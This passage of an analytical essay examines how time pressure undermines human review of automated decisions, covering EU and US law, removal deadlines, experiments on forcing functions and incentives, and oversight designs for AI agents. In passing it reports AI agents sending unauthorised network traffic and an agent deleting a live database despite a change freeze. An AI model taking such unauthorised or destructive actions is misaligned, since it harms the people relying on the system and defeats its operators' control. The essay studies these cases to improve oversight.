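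Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar failure with weapons. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. Nobody both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for it, so nobody meets the tracing condition. At the bank, an executive could close the gap by taking charge of the whole process, including how many seconds each case gets. Until someone does, one could still blame senior managers for not appointing anyone to do so, though that is a different fault from knowingly setting an impossible pace.

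The reply also has less force when the deadline comes from outside. The enemy sets a Patriot crew's decision window, and a lender that slows down alone may lose customers to faster rivals. In such cases, those in charge are still responsible for how they prepared, but not for the shortage of time. Workers sometimes set the pace themselves, as when programmers turn on automatic approval because approval requests annoy them.

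Even when a manager is clearly responsible, some responsibility may stay with the reviewer. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) cite the principle from the Nuremberg trials that acting on orders doesn't transfer responsibility for the act, and they extend it to instructions from a machine. A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds knows that he hasn't read them. How much we can fairly expect of him depends on what he would lose by refusing and whether refusing would change anything.

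### Time as a separate condition of control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human approval as mostly a formality unless the reviewer has good evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the ability to change the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the overseer's capability, which includes authority, skill and willingness, from the feasibility of intervening, which depends partly on urgency and on how often the person has to step in.

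Rosenbacke and colleagues propose treating "temporal capacity" as a distinct condition of control, alongside authority within an organisation and independent oversight from outside it. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome. The definition also requires consequences for those who fail to act when they should.

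The paper's proposals mainly concern companies that build the most advanced AI. Each company would publish how long it took to build a new generation of systems and how long an independent team took to check it. Checking need not be quicker than building, so the comparison is only a warning that unresolved problems may be accumulating. Each company would also commit in advance to the checks it must finish before taking the next step. As an example of delay, the paper cites OpenAI, whose engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until July. The paper would treat running a system that acts faster than people can respond as an irreversible decision, which two people must approve beforehand.

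The paper inconsistently lists time as a separate condition while also calling it a constraint on authority, information, independence and accountability. The second description seems more accurate, because in a short window Ana loses a fact she could have learned or an option she could have used. But listing time separately is useful in practice, because an organisation can truthfully certify that its reviewers are trained and free to refuse while giving them five seconds per case. The authors concede that no theory they cite shows their measures would work, and three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review.

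### Laws that require human judgement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's highest court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it to be protected.

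The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, token involvement doesn't count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time or maximum caseload, but a reviewer who has 1.2 seconds per case can hardly consider all the relevant data.

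The leading ruling is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to meet their payment commitments, and lenders use the scores to decide on loans. The court saw a gap in legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA could then present its score as mere preparation and avoid Article 22. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

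The ruling therefore moves legal responsibility to an earlier stage, much as tracing does. Its test is how strongly the score influences the result, not how long a bank employee spends on the file, so it is harder for a company to escape Article 22 by adding a quick signature. The ruling leaves open the difficult case where a bank's staff read every file carefully but still refuse nearly everyone with a low score because the scores are accurate. The refusal rate alone can't distinguish such a bank from one whose staff read nothing.

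Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems the act classifies as high-risk so that people can monitor them, understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could arguably include enough time, but the act doesn't define it that way. For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't specify how long they must spend.

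*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring a person on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene, and argues that rubber-stamping each output isn't meaningful oversight. On that reading, an overseer with no realistic time to act wouldn't satisfy the law, even though it specifies no review time. Courts haven't settled this because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties may never help Ana, because the act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts the detection of financial fraud.

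Some US states regulate particular decisions, such as denials of health care. Since January 2025, a California law known as SB 1120 has allowed only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's history and circumstances, which would rule out signing a denial without reading the file. The same part of California's code gave insurers at most five business days to decide ordinary requests and 72 hours to decide urgent ones, but it sets no minimum time for the review. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually and use independent medical judgement.

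In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's privacy regulator has issued milder rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027. These rules add duties for businesses that make significant decisions, including dismissals, without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

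| Provision | Time for each review | Workload | Authority to refuse the machine's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 | No minimum | No limit | Implied by the right to human intervention |
| EU guidelines of 2018 | No minimum, but reviewers should consider all relevant data | No limit | Required |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No minimum | No limit, but "support" required | Required |
| California, medical denials | No minimum | No limit | The professional makes the decision |
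| Arizona, medical denials | No minimum, but individual review | No limit | Independent judgement required |
| California, privacy rules | No minimum | No limit | Required for human involvement |

Lawmakers may have good reasons for not setting a minimum review time. A fixed minimum would waste time on easy cases, and a reviewer could meet it by leaving a file open on the screen. But without any rule on workload, an employer can formally comply by giving reviewers the power to reject automated decisions, even if they rarely have time to use it.

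### Laws that require speed

Other laws shorten the decision window directly. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires instant transfers in euros to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour. Banks in the euro area have had to receive these transfers since January 2025 and send them since October 2025. Banks in other EU countries have until January 2027 to start receiving them and until July 2027 to start sending them. The European Commission argued that faster payments would help households and businesses by releasing almost €200 billion in transit on any given day.

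The law allows ten seconds for the whole transfer, which rules out nearly every human check while the payment is under way. Ana's four-minute telephone call would take 24 times that long. The bank can't keep an instant payment pending while someone investigates, but it can refuse a suspicious order automatically and call afterwards. An honest customer then has to send the money again.

The regulation moves some checks to an earlier stage instead. Before customers approve a payment, the bank must tell them whether the recipient's name matches the account number, and it may have to refund them if it fails to do this properly. Customers can also set limits on instant payments. Banks must check at least daily whether their customers are on EU sanctions lists, and must not repeat that check during a transfer. This is close to Wiener's advice to judge before the machine starts. Checking early works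 well for a sanctions list, which exists in advance, but less well for a fraud in which the customer knows the recipient's name and believes a false story.

Deadlines for removing online content leave more time but call for harder judgements. Since June 2022, an EU regulation has required companies that host content to remove terrorist material within one hour of an order from a national authority. Supporters argued that such material does most of its damage soon after it appears, while people are copying it. Within an hour, a member of staff can read the order, check that it is genuine and find the post, though a small company may have nobody working at night. There is rarely time to consult an outside lawyer or hear from the person who posted the material, and certainly not to get a court judgment.

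An official judges the material before the hour begins and must give reasons. The company can report an obvious error in the order, and it must normally keep the removed material for six months in case an appeal succeeds. A wrongful removal can therefore be reversed, although a post about a current protest may be of little use if it is restored a month later.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, once that person makes a valid request. Platforms have had to comply since May 2026. Speed matters because more people can see and copy the image each hour it stays up. A reviewer can look at the image and the request within two days, but may not have time to establish whether the subject consented if that is disputed.

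The EU's Digital Services Act treats ordinary content differently, requiring timely and careful decisions on reports of illegal content without setting a general deadline in hours. When a user complains about a removal, a large platform may not rely on automation alone to decide the complaint. Users therefore get human review after a fast first decision. Susser's work on contesting removals implies, however, that an appeal can't undo the time a post was missing.

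### The French ruling of 2020

In May 2020, the French parliament passed a law against online hate that set two removal deadlines. Websites and hosts would have had one hour after an administrative order to remove terrorist material or child sexual abuse images. Large platforms would have had 24 hours after a report from any user to remove clearly illegal hateful or sexual content. On 18 June, the Constitutional Council struck down both provisions, finding that they restricted freedom of expression in ways that were not necessary, appropriate and proportionate.

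The Council accepted that fighting illegal material was a legitimate aim, but it objected to the one-hour rule because the administration alone would decide what was illegal, and an appeal would not suspend the order. A company had no time to get a decision from a judge before it had to comply, and those who failed to comply risked a year in prison and a €250,000 fine.

The Council also noted that the 24-hour rule would have required platforms to examine every reported post, however many there were, and to judge legal questions that could depend on context. It called the deadline particularly short given the difficulty of these judgements and the risk of numerous, possibly unfounded, reports. Because platforms could have been fined for a first failure, they would have had good reason to remove reported posts whether or not they were clearly illegal.

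A deadline that looks generous can still leave reviewers little time for each report. If a platform has 50 reviewers on duty around the clock and receives 100,000 reports a day, they can spend about 43 seconds on each. If an organised campaign sends a million in a day, they can spend about four. The platform could hire more reviewers for the average day, but it would struggle to find ten times as many overnight, and deleting all reported content would be the cheapest way to avoid a fine.

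The ruling didn't end one-hour deadlines in France, because the EU regulation on terrorist content took effect two years later. In August 2022, the Council upheld the French law implementing it. Under that law, a host or the author of a post can challenge a removal order in an administrative court, which has 72 hours to rule, but the post normally comes down in the meantime.

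## Tests of delays, prompts and limits that protect time to think

Lawmakers have mostly let employers and software designers decide how long a review lasts. To protect that time, they can slow reviewers down, have them spend more of the day on doubtful cases, or change what they see and what they earn. They can also have a person decide before the machine starts, or withhold the outcome until someone has reviewed it. Researchers have run controlled experiments on the changes that affect the reviewer directly. The case for the last two rests mostly on operating experience or argument alone.

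### Making people think before they see the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs this way. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea with 199 online participants working with an AI.

Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. In the simple designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. In the forcing designs, people had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image, or click a button to see the suggestion.

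| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same as the AI's, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

For this first choice, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% and recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

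Forcing raised accuracy over all the meals by only one point. The 19-point gain on the quarter of meals the AI got wrong should have raised it by nearly five, which implies that people did about five points worse on the meals the AI got right, presumably because they also rejected more good suggestions. Forcing would therefore do very little for an employer who wants the most correct answers, but more for one who is mainly concerned about the AI's mistakes.

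The evidence that users dislike forcing is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not trust or like them significantly less. The abstract's claim of a trade-off relies largely on a correlation, in which people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. That could happen under any design, because people who trust a system follow its advice more often. Some dislike would still be unsurprising. An analysis of more than 100 studies, described in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

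People who enjoy effortful thinking also seem to have benefited more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their rate of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. An office that relies on forcing may therefore give the least help to reviewers like these, who need it most.

Nobody in this experiment worked against a deadline, and at work the delay itself could be the main drawback. A 30-second wait on each of 600 cases takes five hours of an eight-hour day, and it would use up Ana's entire thirty-second veto window. Asking for a first answer takes less time. It added 14 seconds per puzzle in the timed experiment by Swaroop and colleagues. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between their three forcing designs, so requiring a click might help as much as requiring a wait, but the groups were too small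 to be sure.

### Giving doubtful cases more of the day

A compulsory wait takes as much time on easy cases as on hard ones. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) looked for a better way to divide the time, and first tested whether extra time helps people who have already seen the machine's advice. Forty-seven online participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, with an AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions so that participants who had learned the task would have a reason to disagree.

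People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected only about 10% of the other predictions however long they had, although a quarter of those were wrong too. Extra time seems to have helped people reject errors they knew enough to spot, without making them more suspicious in general. This is fairly direct evidence that a longer review can improve checking, but the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval for the gain from the extra 15 seconds runs from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

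Rastogi and colleagues then considered a reviewer with T seconds for N cases. If the machine is unsure about a share p of them, and each of these gets t_L seconds while every other case gets t_H, the budget is

p × t_L + (1 − p) × t_H = T/N

The best policy provably gives confident cases the shortest time allowed and doubtful cases all the remaining time, assuming that more time improves accuracy on doubtful cases but not on confident ones. The result follows largely from this assumption.

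Suppose Ana has 600 flagged transfers to review in an eight-hour day. If she divides her time equally, she has 48 seconds for each, too little for her four-minute telephone call. But suppose the detector's result is uncertain for only 60 of them. If she spends 20 seconds on each of the other 540, they take three hours. The remaining five hours give her five minutes for each uncertain transfer, enough to read the screen and make the call.

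The policy fails if the detector makes its errors in cases where it is confident, because Ana gets only 20 seconds for those. Suppose the detector makes 60 errors, and Ana catches 90% of the ones in five-minute cases and 20% of the ones in 20-second cases. If every case got equal time, she would catch 55% of the errors, as in the earlier diffusion model.

| Errors in the 60 doubtful cases | Errors in the 540 confident cases | Caught with equal time | Caught with more time for doubtful cases |
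|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 33 | 47 |
| 30 | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| 10 | 50 | 33 | 19 |

With these numbers, the policy is worthwhile only if more than half the errors occur in the tenth of cases where the detector's confidence is low.

A second experiment with 479 people tested the policy of allowing 25 seconds for each student about whom the AI was unsure and 10 seconds for each of the rest. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in all four groups that had the AI, whether they got equal time, random time or time based on its confidence. People without the AI, who always had 25 seconds, scored 61.9%.

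The altered time limits helped only when the AI was unsure and wrong, and only for people who could also see whether its confidence was high or low. Those people got 43.8% of these cases right, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with the AI. People who never saw the AI's prediction got 61.8% of the same cases right, so even the best arrangement removed only part of the harm done by seeing wrong advice. No group saw the AI's confidence without the altered time limits, so the improvement may have come entirely from showing the confidence.

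People whose time varied without explanation also accepted slightly fewer of the AI's confident predictions, 84% instead of about 88%. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the AI looked worse than it was because the long reviews always came with its least certain advice. An employer who varies reviewers' time should probably tell them why.

The AI's confidence was a poor guide in this experiment. About 30% of its confident predictions were wrong, so roughly six of its 16 errors fell in the half that got the least time. People working without the AI got only 29.8% of these cases right, even with 25 seconds for each. More time would probably not have helped much, because people were drawn to the same wrong answers as the AI. A bank could at least check for this problem by fully reviewing a few randomly chosen cases where its AI is confident. Ten five-minute reviews a day would take Ana about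 47 minutes more than ten short ones.

### Organising the facts or recommending an answer

Software can also save a hurried person time by organising the facts and leaving the judgement to them. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians trained in trauma care. They listened to twelve cases based on real injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each recording lasted about a minute and a half, and they had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it ended.

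In some cases, a display collected the vital signs and examination findings as the recording mentioned them. In others, the display also gave a recommendation at the end, and this was wrong a quarter of the time. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI, a statistically significant difference. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two displays was not significant, so the study does not show that adding recommendations works better than organising the information alone.

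It is also unclear how much the recommendations contributed. In about a third of the 408 decisions where a recommendation was due, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. Only 15 of the 408 changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation, and clinicians did about as well when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right. Mastrianni and colleagues think that late recommendations often worked as a forcing function, because they made people recheck a decision they had already made. That fits what some participants described, but part of the improvement may have come from something else, such as differences between the cases.

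Neither display made people slower. The time limit was not very tight, though, since participants ran out of time in only eight of 816 decisions. About half of the first answers came before the recording reached the physical examination findings, and participants later changed their answer in only 11% of decisions. Giving these clinicians a reason to wait for the last facts might have helped more than a longer limit.

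Eighteen participants took the recommendations into account and twelve ignored them. The drawbacks are partly social. Some participants worried about the legal consequences of overruling a recommendation that stayed on the record, and one surgical resident expected junior doctors to be afraid to contradict the machine. In a real emergency, the software would also receive most facts no earlier than the team, so a recommendation that requires complete information may come too late to use.

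### Paying people to decide for themselves

Reviewers who have enough time may still accept advice unread because checking it earns them nothing. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a simple rule. Let γ be the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost of the effort of working it out. A person who is right with probability P_H when working alone does best to accept the machine's answer whenever its probability of being right, P_AI, satisfies

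P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort of answering independently is worth 1.2p to the person. Avoiding that effort is then worth as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy, so someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept advice from a machine that is right only 60% of the time. An extra 1.5p for each correct independent answer (λ/P_H, or 1.2p divided by 0.8) removes the incentive to accept less accurate advice.

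The researchers tested this on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus a flat 3p bonus for each image they chose to solve themselves and got right. A third earned 3p, plus a targeted 6p bonus that applied only when the AI's confidence was low.

| Payment scheme | Images completed | Accuracy | Accepted the AI's answer without solving |
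|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 25.4 | 64.3% | 51% |
| Flat bonus | 26.9 | 63.2% | 13% |
| Targeted bonus | 23.6 | 65.3% | 20% |

Both bonuses clearly changed behaviour, but it is doubtful that either changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain and one-point loss as highly significant. With 60 people in each group, differences that small relative to the spread of scores would not normally be close to significant, so the result probably depends on how the paper weighted its data. The targeted bonus looked more useful on images that people had tended to classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%.

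The gain may be real, but people with the targeted bonus completed fewer images. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 correct answers per person in five minutes, compared with 16.3 for people with no bonus. The targeted-bonus group also reported a heavier mental load. Such a scheme makes sense where an error does much more harm than an unfinished case.

The flat bonus also encouraged gaming. Some participants said they chose to "solve" an image when they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the money. People on that scheme chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer in 45% of cases, compared with 17% when there was no bonus. Some of those matching answers were surely honest, since a person who judges an image carefully will often reach the same answer as the AI, but an employer would find it hard to tell from the log which ones were.

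### Making the human decision earlier

Some actions leave no time for any of these measures. If an attacker is copying files from a company's computer, waiting even a few minutes for approval to disconnect it may be too long to stop the theft. Ghanem argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) that a company that requires approval for every such action will soon drop the requirement because of the delays it causes. He instead proposes a pre-approved action envelope, a set of actions that the machine may take at once and people audit later. Actions outside the envelope require approval first, and the machine may not take any that cannot wait for it.

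In Ghanem's version, the envelope contains only actions that someone can reverse within a time the organisation can tolerate. He gives the example of a software agent that deleted a live database in 2025 despite instructions declaring a freeze on changes. The company recovered the data from a backup. It then separated the agent's workspace from the live data, improved its ability to undo changes and added a planning-only mode for the agent.

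No trial has tested this proposal, and reversibility can be hard to judge. A bank can reverse a cancelled rent payment in a minute, but the tenant may already have lost the flat. Disconnecting one hospital computer for an hour does little damage, but disconnecting all of them could be a disaster, so an envelope needs to limit the number of actions as well as their type. The later audit also takes human time. If the machine takes 6,000 reversible actions a day and one person audits them, the throughput pressure has only moved to the auditor, and errors may stand until it is too late to undo them.

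Reichel and colleagues make a related proposal for software development, which they call deliberate pacing. They define speed as output per unit of time and pace as how that speed is distributed over time. Under deliberate pacing, a team lets an agent run fast through routine work and stops it before a choice that much of the later work depends on.

| Arrangement | Delay | Attention needed | What the developer can still change |
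|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Long | Very high | Everything, if still paying attention |
| Pause before major choices | Until the developer responds | Moderate | The choice, before work builds on it |
| Watch while the agent runs | None | High | Whatever the developer notices in time |
| Review at the end | None | Moderate | Anything, but possibly with much rework |

Suppose a developer spends 15 minutes reading each time an agent pauses, and two hours on rework when a wrong choice is discovered at the end. If the agent chooses wrongly one time in five and the developer always notices during the pause, each pause saves an average of 24 minutes of rework, which is more than the reading takes. If the agent chooses wrongly one time in ten, the pause saves only 12 minutes and isn't worth making on time saved alone. The delay may also be much longer than the reading, because an agent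 that stops at midnight will probably wait until morning.

Reichel and colleagues warn that a pause can come before there is enough information to judge the choice, and that frequent pauses can add delay without improving anything. They have not tested deliberate pacing. Their paper draws on 20 articles and essays about slowing down software development, most of which assume that people write the code themselves. They plan to compare pauses with continuous monitoring and with review at the end, a comparison a team would need before adopting deliberate pacing.

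### Acting only when the person has run out of time

Automatic ground collision avoidance leaves the decision with the pilot for as long as possible. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014, mainly to protect pilots who pass out in hard turns or lose track of where the ground is. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to reach the last point from which it can pull up, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

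Suppose a fighter is 2,000 metres above the ground, descending at 200 metres a second, and needs 1,000 metres to pull out of the dive. The pilot has five seconds before the recovery must begin. The automatic recovery system waits until almost the end of those five seconds, because acting straight away would often interrupt pilots who were diving on purpose. This leaves pilots nearly the whole window to decide, and the system takes over only when they probably can't or won't respond. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the system recovered the aircraft while his instructor was shouting at him over the radio to pull up.

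The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. This evidence comes from real emergencies and is stronger in that respect than any laboratory result. However, there is no comparison group, and a count of rescues leaves out unnecessary interventions.

The method works partly because pilots almost never want to hit the ground, and because engineers can calculate the last safe moment and know which way to steer. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in Tempe, relies on similar conditions. Ana's fraud detector meets none of these conditions. It can't calculate when she will have learned enough, and neither cancelling nor releasing a transfer is always safe. The method also needs accurate inputs. MCAS, too, moved the controls without the pilots' approval, but it acted on data from a faulty sensor.

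### Holding the outcome

If neither available action is safe, postponing the outcome may help. Circuit breakers and speed bumps in markets do this, but usually too briefly to allow thought. A hold on a suspicious payment can last long enough for a phone call.

Britain extended the time for such holds in October 2024. Banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. They may now take up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need the time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. They must normally tell the customer about the delay and explain the reasons. The EU's ten-second rule does not allow such a hold on an instant payment.

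A hold on a payment can give the bank time to learn something new, such as that the customer has never met the person they are paying. It can also get the customer away from a fraudster who has been telling them to hurry. Neither benefit is certain, because fraudsters coach their victims on what to say to the bank.

Changes in national fraud losses are poor evidence of how well the British holds on suspicious payments work, because the holds began in the same month that banks had to start reimbursing most victims of scams that trick people into sending money. That requirement gave banks a strong reason to improve their other defences. A bank could measure the effect of the holds by holding a random half of its borderline payments and comparing losses between the two halves, although it would have to let some suspicious payments through.

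The test result that would justify holding payments depends heavily on how accurate the fraud detector is. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments of £2,000 each, 100 of them are frauds, and its calls to customers stop 40 of the frauds. The holds save £80,000 and delay 900 honest payments, so they are worthwhile if the average harm to each honest customer is less than about £89. If only ten of the 1,000 are frauds and the calls stop four, that threshold falls to about £8. A late deposit on a house could easily cost a customer more than either amount.

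### When extra time is wasted or harmful

More time can help people use what they already know. The participants in Rastogi's first experiment got no new facts in their extra 15 seconds, but they rejected more of the wrong predictions. The common objection that delays add nothing unless they bring new information is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it holds for the Patriot crews and for the Israeli officers who reportedly checked only a target's sex. When the missing fact is somewhere else, people need permission and a way to get it, such as a telephone and a caseload that leaves time for the call.

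Repetition is a more serious problem for prompts. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands much less often late in a session than early on. Buçinca's participants answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes, too short a test to show whether requiring people to answer before seeing the advice would still work after several months. By then, reviewers might type any answer to make the advice appear.

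Asking reviewers less often should help, and action envelopes and confidence-based review both allow it. Ghanem also recommends planting known errors among the real cases for reviewers to find. He cites research in which experts who had stopped paying attention to reliable automation became vigilant again when its reliability varied. Six planted cases in a day of 600 would take up 1% of a reviewer's time and would also show the employer how many errors that reviewer catches.

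Waiting can harm people, such as an injured child who needs blood or a family waiting for benefits. The harm depends partly on what happens during the delay. The car in Tempe kept moving at almost full speed during the one-second braking delay, whereas a bank that holds a payment while it telephones the customer can still send or cancel the payment.
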